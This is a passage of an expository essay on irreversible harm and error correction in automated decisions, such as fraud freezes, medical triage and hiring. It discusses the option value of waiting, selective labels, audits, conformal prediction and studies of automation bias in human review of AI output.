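The first objection to the precautionary principle is that waiting can itself be irreversible, as it could be for the 58-year-old man with nausea and an aching jaw. Suppose the health line thinks there is a 5 percent chance that he is having a heart attack. Suppose also that an unnecessary ambulance does one unit of harm, including the delay to other patients, and that each hour without treatment does 20 units if he is having a heart attack. These figures are invented and have no clinical basis.

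Sending an ambulance now has an expected harm of 0.95 units, since 95 percent of such journeys are unnecessary. The alternative is to wait two hours for a nurse to ring him back. Even if the nurse's judgment is always right, the expected harm of waiting is 5 percent of 40 units, or 2 units, which is more than twice the expected harm of sending the ambulance now. Waiting is better only if the nurse can ring within 57 minutes. If she can ring in ten, the expected harm falls to about 0.17 units, and waiting is clearly better.

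This objection is correct, but it weakens a rule of always waiting more than it weakens the option-value argument, whose third premise already requires that waiting do little harm. Sunstein similarly argues that "wait and learn" makes sense in climate policy only if little is lost by deferring action, and that people who worry about irreversible warming usually prefer "act, then learn". In triage, acting is usually the choice that keeps options open. A health line can often act and learn at the same time by sending an ambulance while a nurse rings the caller. If the nurse finds that he has indigestion, the dispatcher can turn the ambulance round, but if he is having a heart attack, nobody can recover the two hours lost by waiting.

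Either choice can also cause irreversible harm. If the water company leaves a suspicious login connected, an intruder may copy customer records that nobody can get back. If it cuts the login off, a genuine engineer may be unable to finish the repair, and the pump may fail. Sunstein describes similar conflicts in environmental policy, where a country that burns less coal may come to rely more on nuclear power, which has its own irreversible risks. He adds that money spent on reducing emissions is often unrecoverable too. A rule to avoid irreversible harm cannot settle such cases, because it forbids both choices.

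The company therefore has to compare how likely and how bad each loss is. It should also look for a third choice, such as leaving the engineer connected to the pump controller while blocking access to customer records. Organisations often treat inaction as neutral because it leaves no log entry, so an assessment should list the irreversible effects of doing nothing next to those of acting.

### Counting severity twice

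A second objection is that irreversibility is already part of severity, so giving it extra weight counts it twice. Sunstein accepts much of this for one meaning of "irreversible". Pollution that kills 200 people does more harm than pollution that makes 200 people ill, partly because death is permanent. Losing a wisdom tooth is also permanent, but that doesn't justify special precautions to prevent it.

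An assessor who adds extra weight for irreversibility to the expected-harm formula risks double counting, because Nagaraj and Lee already include the chance of recovery in severity. For example, if nobody could undo a wrongful freeze, the assessor would enter the full £200 as its severity. Doubling that figure because the harm was irreversible would count the same fact twice.

But severity does not include the value of waiting. Two payments can both risk an unrecoverable £1,000, yet only one may be worth holding, because a phone call could settle the doubt about it, while nothing could do so for the other. The bank accounts for this by including the hold among its choices. Fisher and Hanemann agree with an earlier critic that option value is a result of a well-structured analysis and cannot be estimated separately and added in. The table already includes the £65.70, so the bank should not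 subtract it again from the cost of holding the payment.

Many organisations will lack the figures for such a calculation and may instead use a rough rule, such as requiring stronger evidence before any irreversible action. The rule is a reasonable substitute for the full comparison. But adding it to a comparison that already covers recovery and waiting would make the organisation too cautious about irreversible actions and too relaxed about everything else.

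### Many small errors

A third objection is that focusing too much on irreversible harm can lead people to overlook a larger total of ordinary harm. The bank in the earlier example wrongly freezes 9,990 accounts a year. If £80 of harm remains unrecovered in each case, the total is £799,200. Suppose the bank's software also sends one customer's file to a stranger each year, doing £50,000 of harm that nobody can undo. The freezes do about 16 times as much harm as the leaked file, so a bank that dealt with irreversible errors first, whatever their size, would spend its money on the smaller problem.

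Adding up the totals is the right place to start, and the option-value argument doesn't give one irreversible error priority over thousands of others. But one reason to look beyond the totals is that they leave out how the harm is distributed. Thousands of people can each absorb a loss of £80, but a loss of £50,000 might ruin the one person who suffers it.

The other reason is that some losses are unique. If triage software could either prevent one patient from losing an eye or spare 5,000 callers a ten-minute wait, many people would choose to save the eye without working out how bad a ten-minute wait is. Assessors can report unique losses separately for whoever sets the priorities, but they can't calculate how many short waits one eye is worth.

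### One-way and two-way decisions

Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, gave managers a simpler rule in his letter to shareholders for 2015. He compared irreversible decisions to one-way doors and advised making them slowly and carefully. Most decisions, he argued, are two-way doors, because a company that dislikes the result can reverse them. He wanted small groups to make those quickly, and warned that large companies become slower and less inventive when they apply the slow process to everything.

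The rule partly fits the option-value argument, because a company that can easily reverse a decision can try it and learn from the result, so it gains little by studying the matter first. But Bezos was writing about a company's decisions about its own business, where the party affected by a decision can also reverse it. When a bank freezes the café owner's account, the bank can lift the freeze at any time, but the owner has to wait for it to do so. The rule also concerns single decisions, while a threshold for freezing accounts leads to many. A manager who quickly approves a new threshold can change it the following month, but by then the software may have frozen hundreds of innocent customers' accounts, and some of the effects will be permanent.

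A fourth objection is that people may take less care over a decision once someone has called it reversible. An analyst who believes that a customer can always complain has less reason to read the file. But a wrongful freeze costs £200 if it cannot be undone and £80 if it can, so the bank and its customers still gain from the undo process unless carelessness makes wrongful freezes more than two and a half times as common.

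However, carelessness can also weaken the undo process. Suppose wrongful freezes double, and the extra complaints create a backlog that cuts the recovered share of the harm from 60 to 20 percent. For every wrongful freeze the bank used to make, it now makes two, each leaving £160 of harm unrecovered. The total is £320, compared with £200 if nobody could undo freezes and analysts had stayed careful. An organisation can guard against this by limiting the error rate for reversible decisions as well as irreversible ones, and by checking how much harm it actually recovers.

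### When only prevention works

Some irreversible harms are so large that an organisation wants a guarantee against them. Nagaraj and Lee prove that, under certain assumptions, neither review nor reversibility can provide one. Their model has three types of control. Review detects and blocks harmful actions. Reversibility limits the damage and repairs it afterwards. Prevention makes an action impossible, for example by never giving an AI agent the permission it would need.

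The organisation sets a limit on the average loss in its worst sessions, say the worst 1 percent. Let *p* be the probability that a session includes an irreversible catastrophe, *θ* the smallest loss such a catastrophe can cause, and 1 − *τ* the share of sessions that counts as the worst. However much the organisation spends on review and undo, the average loss in those sessions is at least:

*θ* × min{1, *p* / (1 − *τ*)}

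In the paper's illustration, a catastrophe costs at least $50,000 and happens in about 0.59 percent of sessions. Catastrophes can therefore make up about 59 percent of the worst 1 percent of sessions, which puts the average loss in that group at at least about $29,700. In the simulation, the average was about $148,000 because most catastrophes cost more than the minimum. Both figures exceed the $2,500 limit. A designer with estimates of *p* and *θ* can do this calculation before building anything, and if the result exceeds the limit, no amount of review or undo will be enough.

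The result depends heavily on the assumption that review cannot stop the irreversible action. Under that assumption, it is not surprising that more review doesn't help. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that the assumption describes how a particular system is built, and that designers have to defend it for each system. The claim about undo is much safer, since a harm that someone can undo is not irreversible.

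Whether the assumption holds depends mainly on when the review takes place. If an agent emails a customer's medical file and a monitor reads the log a minute later, the review comes too late, and the theorem applies. If the bank holds a payment until an analyst has checked it, the theorem does not apply. In the earlier example, the check stopped 90 percent of frauds and cut the expected fraud loss from £100 to £10.

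When review can stop an irreversible action with probability *q*, the minimum loss is multiplied by 1 − *q*, and review can replace some prevention. But review may still have to be extremely reliable. To bring the simulated $148,000 below the $2,500 limit, reviewers would have to stop more than 98 percent of catastrophic actions. In another of Nagaraj and Lee's simulations, reviewers blocked 90 percent of the harmful actions they examined but could not examine every action. Even with the maximum review the model allowed, about 660 catastrophes remained per million sessions. An organisation that relies on review to stop an irreversible action therefore needs to know what share of all such actions review stops, counting those that no reviewer sees.

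Prevention is most attractive when the organisation can do without the dangerous action. The water company can let its security agent disable accounts but never delete them, and lose almost nothing. But a bank cannot forbid all payments to new payees, because most of these payments are genuine and customers need to make them. Nagaraj and Lee also suggest sending irreversible actions through a separate process, outside the agent's control, with its own authorisation.

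Removing permissions does even less to prevent harm from inaction. A health line could forbid its software to place any caller low in the queue, but if every call is marked urgent, a man having a heart attack waits behind people with sprained ankles. To prevent that, the health line has to recognize his emergency in time and move him ahead of them.

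## Noticing a wrong decision in time

A health line can correct a low ranking only if someone notices the mistake while an ambulance would still help. The same holds for other decisions. An organisation can prevent the harm from a wrong decision only if:

time to correct < time to harm

Time to harm is the time from when a decision takes effect until nobody can prevent its harm. Time to correct is the time it takes to notice the mistake, choose to change the decision, and put the change into effect.

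Suppose the bank freezes the café owner's account at noon on Wednesday, and the wages have to be paid from it by six on Friday morning. The time to harm is 42 hours. The bank needs 20 hours to review a complaint and one more to reopen the account. If the owner learns of the freeze after six hours, when their card fails, the correction takes 27 hours and the wages go out on time. If the owner learns of it only at six on Thursday evening, when the supplier rings, the correction takes 51 hours and the wages are late, even though the bank worked just as fast.

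### A precedent from car engineering

Car makers design safety systems around the same condition. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, defines a "fault tolerant time interval". *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues, 2024) explains that this is the shortest time between a fault and a possible hazardous event. *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) states that the time to detect the fault plus the time to bring the car into a safe state must be less than that interval. For example, if a steering fault can push a car out of its lane after 200 milliseconds, a mechanism that takes 100 milliseconds to react is fast enough if it detects the fault in 60 milliseconds, but not if detection takes 150.

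Engineers have since used these intervals outside mechanical safety. *Correct and Control Complex IoT Systems* (2020) adapts them to IT systems. *A Multilayered Security Infrastructure for Connected Vehicles* (2023) applies them to cyberattacks on cars and reports that one part of the automatic response took up to 1.7 seconds.

The standard uses the shortest time to harm because a safety mechanism that is fast enough on average will still fail in the most urgent cases. Average correction times are misleading for the same reason. If the bank corrects nine wrongful freezes in ten within four hours and the tenth takes 84 hours, the average is at most 12 hours, but one customer in ten misses a payday 42 hours away. The bank should therefore measure the share of errors it corrects in time.

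Jones and colleagues point out that engineers can record exactly when a fault begins, but usually rely on subjective judgment to decide when the hazard begins. Similarly, a bank's log shows the minute of the freeze, but not when the supplier will sell the goods to someone else. The estimates below are equally rough, and an organisation should replace them with times from its own records.

| Wrong decision | Time to harm | Time to notice | Time to decide and act | In time? |
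|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer locked out during a repair | 3 hours, until the water tank runs low | Seconds | 1 hour with an administrator on call, 6 without | Only with an administrator on call |
| Intruder left connected | Minutes, until the intruder copies the records | Days or weeks | 10 minutes | No |
| Café owner's account frozen | 42 hours | 6 hours | 21 hours | Yes |
| Thief's transfer released | 1 hour, until the money moves on | A day or more | 1 hour | No |
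| Suitable applicant rejected | 4 weeks, until someone else accepts the job | Usually never | A few days | No |
| Heart attack ranked low | Minutes to a few hours | Up to 2 hours, when a nurse rings | 20 minutes | Sometimes |

The engineer and the café owner notice the errors quickly, so the water company and the bank can prevent more harm by responding faster. A faster response would do little for the rejected applicant, because nobody knows there is anything to correct.

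### Why many errors stay silent

An employer that rejects an applicant never sees how well that person would have done the job. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this the selective labels problem in 2017. A label is the true outcome of a case, such as whether a payment was fraudulent. The labels are selective because the organisation's decisions determine which outcomes it sees.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) compares an algorithm with American judges in bail decisions, which determine whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail. Court records show whether released defendants committed new crimes, but not what jailed defendants would have done if released. The researchers could not assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar files, because a judge may have noticed something in court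 that the file leaves out.

*From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other fields with the same problem, including medical testing, hiring, lending and financial auditing. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the problem is especially common in decisions that screen people in or out.

Fraud control produces lopsided evidence. If a bank releases a fraudulent payment, the victim will probably report it, but if it blocks a genuine one, it may never learn of the mistake. The customer may complain, but that doesn't prove the payment was genuine, because a thief with a stolen password would complain too. A manager who sees only the missed frauds, and not the wrongly blocked customers, has a reason to make the system stricter. Errors in medical triage are easier to discover, because a heart attack continues whatever the software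 decides, and the patient will often appear in hospital records if someone checks them.

Statistics can recover only some of the missing information. Suppose software rejects 900 of 1,000 applicants, and the employer later finds that 60 of the remaining 100 are suitable. On this evidence alone, the number of suitable people among the 900 could be anything from 0 to 900. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) narrows a range to a single estimate by assuming that applicants with the same recorded details are equally likely to be suitable whether or not they were selected, and that every kind of applicant has some chance of selection. A fixed threshold breaks the second assumption. If software rejects everyone who scores below 40, the employer has no selected applicants with a score of 30 to learn from.

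In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) warn that the usual corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail here, even when the records contain everything relevant. They propose using cases on which experts consistently agree. For example, if experienced recruiters always reject a certain kind of applicant, an analyst could treat those applicants as unsuitable. But if the recruiters all share a prejudice, the analyst would mistake it for evidence that the applicants are unsuitable.

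Another method, called contraction, uses differences between decision-makers. Some judges release more defendants than others, and the outcomes of those extra releases are on record. Researchers can start with the people a lenient judge released and let the algorithm pick some of them to jail, until the release rate matches a strict judge's. If both judges had similar cases, researchers can then compare crime among the people the algorithm would release with crime among those the strict judge released. Contraction can test only policies stricter than the lenient judge's. An employer could use it to test whether its software chooses whom to reject better than a strict recruiter does, but not whether all its recruiters have been too strict.

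D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the underlying difficulty that the data for judging a new system come from the decisions it is supposed to improve. An organisation usually has to collect new information to find silent errors.

### Tests on written cases

The easiest way to get new information is to test the system on invented cases. Testers write cases whose correct answers they already know, run them through the system and count its mistakes. Selective labels do not affect such a test, because the testers know the correct answer whatever the system decides. They can also change one detail at a time, such as a patient's race, without putting anyone at risk.

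In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool that answers health questions, and researchers tested it that month. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), doctors wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions, with and without measurements such as laboratory results. The researchers ran all 60 versions under 16 conditions, varying the patient's race and gender, whether someone had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle such as having no insurance. In each of its 960 responses, the tool had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to an emergency department immediately.

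The tool under-triaged 52 percent of emergencies, rating them as less urgent than the doctors had. It typically advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. For conditions that the patient could safely monitor at home, 65 percent of its responses rated the condition as more urgent than the doctors had.

The 52 percent rate comes from 64 responses about two emergencies, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the patient in 33 of them, 28 of which were about asthma. After a peer reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, the researchers added a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta. None of the 128 responses to these under-triaged the patient, which brings the rate across all six emergencies down to 17 percent. According to the published peer review file, the same reviewer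 objected that the 16 conditions barely changed the answers, so the study had not really run 960 separate tests.

The most detailed criticism is *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026). ChatGPT Health was not available in the researchers' region, so they gave the four asthma and ketoacidosis texts to six other models. The models under-triaged 17 percent of the time with the original wording and answer format, 50 percent when the researchers rewrote the cases as ordinary messages and let the models answer freely, and 21 percent when the models had to answer those same messages with a single letter.

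Every free-text "miss" was scored as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, but many of these answers told the patient to get help the same day, or to go to hospital if a glucose reading was high. Across all cases, 60 percent of free-text answers made the next step depend on something the patient had to check or report. In a real conversation the patient could reply, but the test ended after one message.

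The criticism shows that the answer format can greatly change the measured error rate. It does not show that ChatGPT Health is safe, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test it. The correct answers are also disputed, since the doctor who checked responses for the team did not agree that the asthma patient clearly needed an emergency department.

The two groups also disagree about how the tool would perform with real users. Ramaswamy and colleagues think it would probably do worse, because people leave out important details. Their critics reply that a chatbot can ask for those details. OpenAI told Pulse, a British magazine for family doctors, that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product. Only data from actual use could settle this, and Ramaswamy and colleagues had none. They did find that the January 2026 version could recognise a danger and still give poor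 advice. In one asthma case, the chatbot described early signs of respiratory failure but told the patient to wait, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026).

Testing with written cases can therefore reveal a specific weakness before anyone gets hurt, but not how often such cases occur or how real people would describe them and respond to the advice.

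### Running the system without effect

In a parallel run, the system scores real cases as they arrive, but staff decide them as before, without seeing the scores. The organisation then compares the scores with the decisions. It learns how many people the system would flag, how well the system handles badly completed forms and where its results differ from staff decisions. A parallel run does not show how staff would behave once they saw the scores, or how thieves would adapt to them.

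Selective labels remain a problem because the staff's decisions now determine which outcomes are observed. Suppose a recruiter interviews 100 of 1,000 applicants and the software would also have chosen 100, with 60 people on both lists. The employer learns how good the recruiter's other 40 choices were, but nothing about the 40 people only the software chose or the 860 on neither list. The employer can close part of this gap by interviewing the software's 40 as well.

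Several studies of triage tools have similarly compared the tool's advice with a nurse's or doctor's assessment of the same patient. In *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026) searched for studies that tested such tools with real patients and found four. All four tested tools that follow fixed rules, so their results may not apply to machine learning or chatbots.

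Under-triage ranged from 2 to 17.2 percent, partly because the studies counted it differently. The study with the lowest figure counted only missed urgent cases that could have led to harm. The study with the highest figure counted 151 of 877 patients as under-triaged but classed 97.6 percent of its results as safe, because it treated many of the under-triaged cases as harmless.

The review reports that no study found a serious adverse event caused by the tools, but its table lists adverse events as "not assessed" in all four studies. Even if researchers had followed up all 1,303 patients in the pooled results and found no harm, the true rate could still have been as high as about one in 430. In October 2025, people in England sent their doctors' practices 8.3 million online consultation requests. Not all of these went through AI triage, but at that volume a rate of one in 430 would mean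 about 19,000 harmed patients a month.

In *The use of artificial intelligence models for interpretation and triage*, Foley, Hession and colleagues (2026) searched a register in February 2026 and found no completed systematic review of AI that sorts referral letters.

### The Epic sepsis model

A parallel run should also record when each score arrived, because a correct warning can come too late to help. The sepsis model whose alerts were mostly false is an example. It was made by Epic, which supplies electronic health records to many American hospitals. Wong and colleagues found the false alerts when they tested the model on University of Michigan patients, in a study published in 2021. Only 7 percent of the sepsis patients were flagged by the model and had not promptly received antibiotics. Doctors were already treating the other sepsis patients it flagged.

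Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. According to the health news site STAT, the company changed its definition of when sepsis begins, made the model depend less on doctors' antibiotic orders, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients.

In 2024 Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, studied timing directly in the original version. They calculated how often the model scored a patient with sepsis higher than a patient without it, where guessing would achieve 50 percent. The model achieved 62 percent using all its scores up to the point where a patient met the criteria for sepsis, but 47 percent using only scores from before doctors had shown signs of suspecting sepsis, for instance by ordering a blood culture. The original model's scores had apparently reflected what doctors already suspected and given them no useful warning beyond that. A hospital that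 uses the second version should run a test that takes timing into account, because it cannot assume either that the fault remains or that Epic has fixed it.

### Random audits of rejected cases

To find wrongful rejections, an organisation can check a random sample of them. An employer might pick 60 rejected applications by lottery and have experienced recruiters assess them, ideally mixed with accepted ones so that the recruiters do not know which are which. If a share *e* of all rejections is wrong, the chance that a sample of *n* contains at least one error is:

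1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*

If 5 percent of rejections are wrong, a sample of 60 has about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.95^60) of containing at least one wrong rejection. If only 1 percent are wrong, the chance falls to 45 percent, and the employer would need a sample of 299 to reach 95 percent.

By the same calculation, if the recruiters find no errors in 60 rejections, the employer can be 95 percent confident that the true error rate is below about 5 percent, but cannot conclude that it is zero. If they find three errors, the estimate is 5 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 14 percent. To compare older and younger applicants, the employer would need a separate sample of each group, and larger samples to detect a modest difference.

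These figures hold only if the recruiters recognise every error in the sample. If they recognise only half, the chance of finding at least one falls from 95 to 78 percent. Recruiters who only reread the application could also share the software's biases, so an interview or a work test is a better check.

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes a line of research in which the decision-maker deliberately chooses which true outcomes to collect. The bank could do this most directly by releasing a random 60 of the payments its model flags. About five would be frauds, costing some £2,500 if each loses £500. Telephoning the customers first would be cheaper, though a good liar might deceive the caller. The water company should not let suspicious logins through as an experiment, but it can ring 60 of the employees whose access it withdrew. A health line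 can have nurses ring back a random sample of the callers it ranked low.

Timing determines whom an audit helps. Suppose the employer decides to reject 4,000 people, 200 of them wrongly. A sample of 60 will include about three of the 200. If the audit takes place before the rejections go out, the employer can interview those three. If the error rate is high, it can also hold the other rejections and change the threshold. A year later, the same audit would help only future applicants.

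### Monitoring outcomes and drift

An audit describes the period its sample came from. The system can get worse afterwards because its cases change, someone updates the software, or thieves learn what it looks for. Monitoring, which means measuring repeatedly, would reveal this.

Outcome monitoring compares decisions with what happened later, as Sexton did for England's urgent-care line. It measures actual errors, but only once the outcomes are known. Hospital visits take a day to appear, fraud reports may take weeks and a new employee's performance may take a year. Outcome monitoring also misses any outcome that the decision prevented.

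Drift monitoring is faster because it can be done before outcomes are known. It tracks the inputs, the scores and the share of cases the system flags, and warns staff when they change. A change does not prove that the system has become less accurate, and some serious faults barely affect these numbers. In the earlier example, a bank that handles 100,000 payments a day would flag about 1,089, of which 90 are frauds. If an update doubled the rate of false flags, the total would rise to more than 2,000, and the bank would notice that day.

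Suppose instead that the update made the model miss half the frauds it used to catch. The daily total of flags would fall by only 45, and chance alone would produce a drop of that size about one day in twelve. Over a week, the shortfall of about 315 flags would stand out if the bank's payments were otherwise steady. By then the model would have missed 315 additional frauds, worth £157,500 at £500 each. The bank could find the fault sooner by testing the model on known past frauds after every update.

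Triage tools are still rarely monitored. Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage in Primary Care*, found that few studies reported regular checks after a tool went into use, or tracked its performance for different groups of patients. They suggest setting limits in advance, such as a difference of no more than 5 percent in sensitivity between groups, and reviewing the model when it exceeds them. Monitoring is needed because the people using a tool can change quickly. Monthly online consultation requests in England tripled between October 2023 and October 2025, and a tool tested on earlier users may now receive quite different descriptions of illness.

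### Abstention and conformal prediction

Audits and monitoring mostly find errors after the decision. Abstention prevents some errors by having the system leave uncertain cases to a person, as in the bank's rule of holding payments with a 3 to 48 percent chance of fraud.

Abstention helps only when the system is uncertain about the cases it gets wrong. A model that gives the man with the heart attack a 1 percent chance of needing urgent help will not pass his call to a nurse. A chatbot's claim to be "90 percent confident" may also be a poor guide because, as Fraile Navarro and colleagues note, the wording of the question can change the number. Abstention also achieves little if the nurses miss the same errors. It takes up their time as well, and a backlog of calls can make the correction too late, just as a backlog can remove the benefit of holding payments.

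Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, gives a more exact rule for when to abstain. The system produces a set of possible answers instead of one, with a guarantee about how often the set includes the right answer. For a health line that answers "urgent" or "can wait", a simple version works as follows.

1. The health line sets aside *n* past calls whose true urgency it knows and which the model did not learn from.
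2. For each call, it subtracts from one the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. The result is a surprise score, which is high when the model was badly wrong.
3. It chooses the share of misses it will accept, *α*, and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. It takes the score at position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up, as its limit.
4. For each new caller, it keeps every answer whose surprise score would be no higher than the limit. If both answers remain, a nurse decides.

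With 199 past calls and an *α* of 10 percent, the limit is the 180th lowest score. If that score is 0.8, the system keeps any answer with a probability of at least 20 percent. A caller with a 45 percent chance of needing urgent help goes to a nurse, while one with a 12 percent chance gets "can wait".

The set will include the right answer for at least 90 percent of callers on average, even if the model is poor. A poor model will, however, send more people to the nurse. The guarantee requires the past and new calls to be exchangeable, meaning they could have arrived in any order without changing the probabilities. A flu epidemic, a redesigned form or a new group of users can break this assumption.

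A system can also meet an average guarantee and still make the errors that matter most. If 5 percent of callers need urgent help, a system that always answers "can wait" is right for 95 percent of callers, which meets the 90 percent guarantee, but it misses every emergency. The health line can avoid this by setting a separate limit using only past urgent calls. It needs at least 19 such calls to guarantee that it will miss no more than 5 percent of urgent callers on average. With only 19, the limit is the highest score among them, so one unusual call could send a large share of callers to the nurse.

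Selective labels affect this method too, because the health line, bank or employer can use only past cases whose outcome it knows. If the bank sets its limit using payments it released, the guarantee does not cover payments like the ones it blocked. To cover those, the bank would first have to release or check a random sample of blocked payments to find out how many were genuine.

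## Human review before a decision takes effect

A system that abstains hands its uncertain cases to a person, but many organisations have a person review every case. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which only 21 percent of companies rejected job applicants without human review. Human review protects an applicant only if the reviewer can spot a wrong result and change it.

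To do that, the reviewer needs evidence about the case that does not come from the AI, enough time to weigh it, the competence to judge it and the authority to change the outcome. Chatham House, a British policy institute, sets similar conditions for asylum decisions and stresses that officials need the authority to reject an AI result in practice as well as in law. An analyst who sees only a fraud score has no independent evidence, however long they study the score. The Australian aged-care delegates may know a great deal about a case, but they cannot change the algorithm's result. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adds attention and motivation as conditions, since a reviewer who meets all the others may still stop checking the cases.

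### What a review has to achieve

The argument for review is that AI makes mistakes and a competent person will correct some of them before they do harm. This depends on the reviewer recognising errors, leaving correct results alone and reaching each case in time.

Suppose a share *e* of the AI's results is wrong. The reviewer corrects a share *c* of the wrong results, but also spoils a share *d* of the right ones. Then:

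error rate after review = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*d*

Review lowers the error rate only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*d*, where *e* is the AI's error rate, *c* is the share of its errors that reviewers correct, and *d* is the share of its correct outputs that reviewers make wrong. Suppose triage software ranks 10 percent of callers wrongly, and a nurse corrects half of those rankings but changes 6 percent of the correct ones to wrong ones. The error rate rises from 10 to 10.4 percent. When the AI is usually right, a small tendency to overrule it wrongly can cancel the benefit of review.

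Review is much more useful for the bank's fraud flags, because 9,990 of the 10,890 flags are false. Suppose an analyst checks each flag before the bank freezes the account, clears 60 percent of the false flags and mistakenly clears 20 percent of the real frauds. The analyst overturns correct results at more than three times the nurse's rate, but has far fewer correct results to overturn, only 900. The analyst prevents 5,994 wrongful freezes, worth about £1.2 million at £200 each, and lets through 180 frauds, which cost £90,000 at £500 each.

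### When reviewers follow wrong advice

People may fail to correct an AI because of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation. *Augmentation or erosion* reports an example from medicine, in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. Both groups had independent information, because they could see the images themselves.

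Training does not remove the problem either. In 2025, researchers in Pakistan ran a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors in the advice on three cases. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70 percent of the doctors consulted the advice.

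Doctors given error-free AI advice scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and doctors given flawed advice scored 73.3 percent. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Doctors' performance therefore depended on the quality of the advice. But the trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether doctors given flawed advice would have done better with none. Some of the gap could come from their not getting good advice on three cases, rather than from the bad advice they received.

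Wilson and colleagues, most of them at the University of Washington, tested whether people correct a biased hiring tool. They recruited 528 usable participants online, without requiring them to be hiring professionals, and gave them résumés for 16 occupations. In each task, participants had four minutes to choose three of five applicants for interview. Four of the applicants were about equally qualified. Two of these were White, and the other two were both Asian, both Black or both Hispanic. The fifth applicant was plainly unsuitable, which let the researchers discard answers from people who weren't paying attention. The researchers simulated the AI recommendations so that they could control the bias in them.

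Without AI recommendations, participants chose White and non-White applicants at similar rates. When the simulated AI favoured White applicants for high-status jobs about three times in four, participants did the same. When it recommended only White applicants for those jobs, participants favoured them 90 percent of the time, and when it recommended only non-White applicants, participants favoured them about 91 percent of the time. Some participants who called the recommendations poor or unimportant still shifted towards them.

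The study's design made the AI's recommendations easy to follow. The four applicants were about equally good, so a participant lost nothing by using the AI to break the tie. Nobody had enough cases to see a pattern. Real recruiters face both conditions fairly often. An employer with hundreds of applicants has many near-ties. A recruiter who handles one vacancy cannot see what the software does across the others, so individual review is a poor way to find a bias that shows only in the totals.

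Other studies found much less automation bias. In the trial in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists adopted a harmful AI error in only 12 of 5,264 observations (0.2 percent). However, the AI was wrong in only 120 observations, so there was about one harmful adoption for every ten AI errors. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients, in which researchers found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors who received a chatbot's report and the notes of doctors who did not. This suggests that the doctors weren't copying the chatbot, but the result doesn't show what they would have done with a wrong report.

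The studies with the largest effects used simulated or altered advice that was wrong in 30 or 50 percent of the relevant cases, so their figures do not estimate how often reviewers go wrong in practice. A better system may make its reviewers less careful. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2022 experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a high-quality AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one.

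### When reviewers ignore good advice

Reviewers can also overrule an AI that is right. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre found this in a large experiment with professionals, described by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

The researchers had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and decide how much of a loan to repay. They used the results to train two kinds of AI. A "generic" AI used gender and nationality in its predictions and favoured men and Germans, while a "fair" AI ignored both. Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between 12 pairs of applicants, with help from the fair AI, the generic AI or neither. The professionals earned more if they chose people who performed well. The researchers told them whether their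 AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the two AIs equally often, but didn't follow either very closely. Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly higher grade, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Most of them would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion (rejecting advice because it comes from an algorithm) rather than automation bias.

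Yet the discriminatory AI changed the outcomes. Without AI, the professionals favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI. The professionals' own preferences also continued to affect their decisions, and the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality. A reviewer can thus be too sceptical to benefit from good advice and still adopt some of the AI's bias.

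In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals said they wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule an AI. They also saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. Formal authority may make little difference if reviewers think that using it would be disloyal.

### People, AI and the two together

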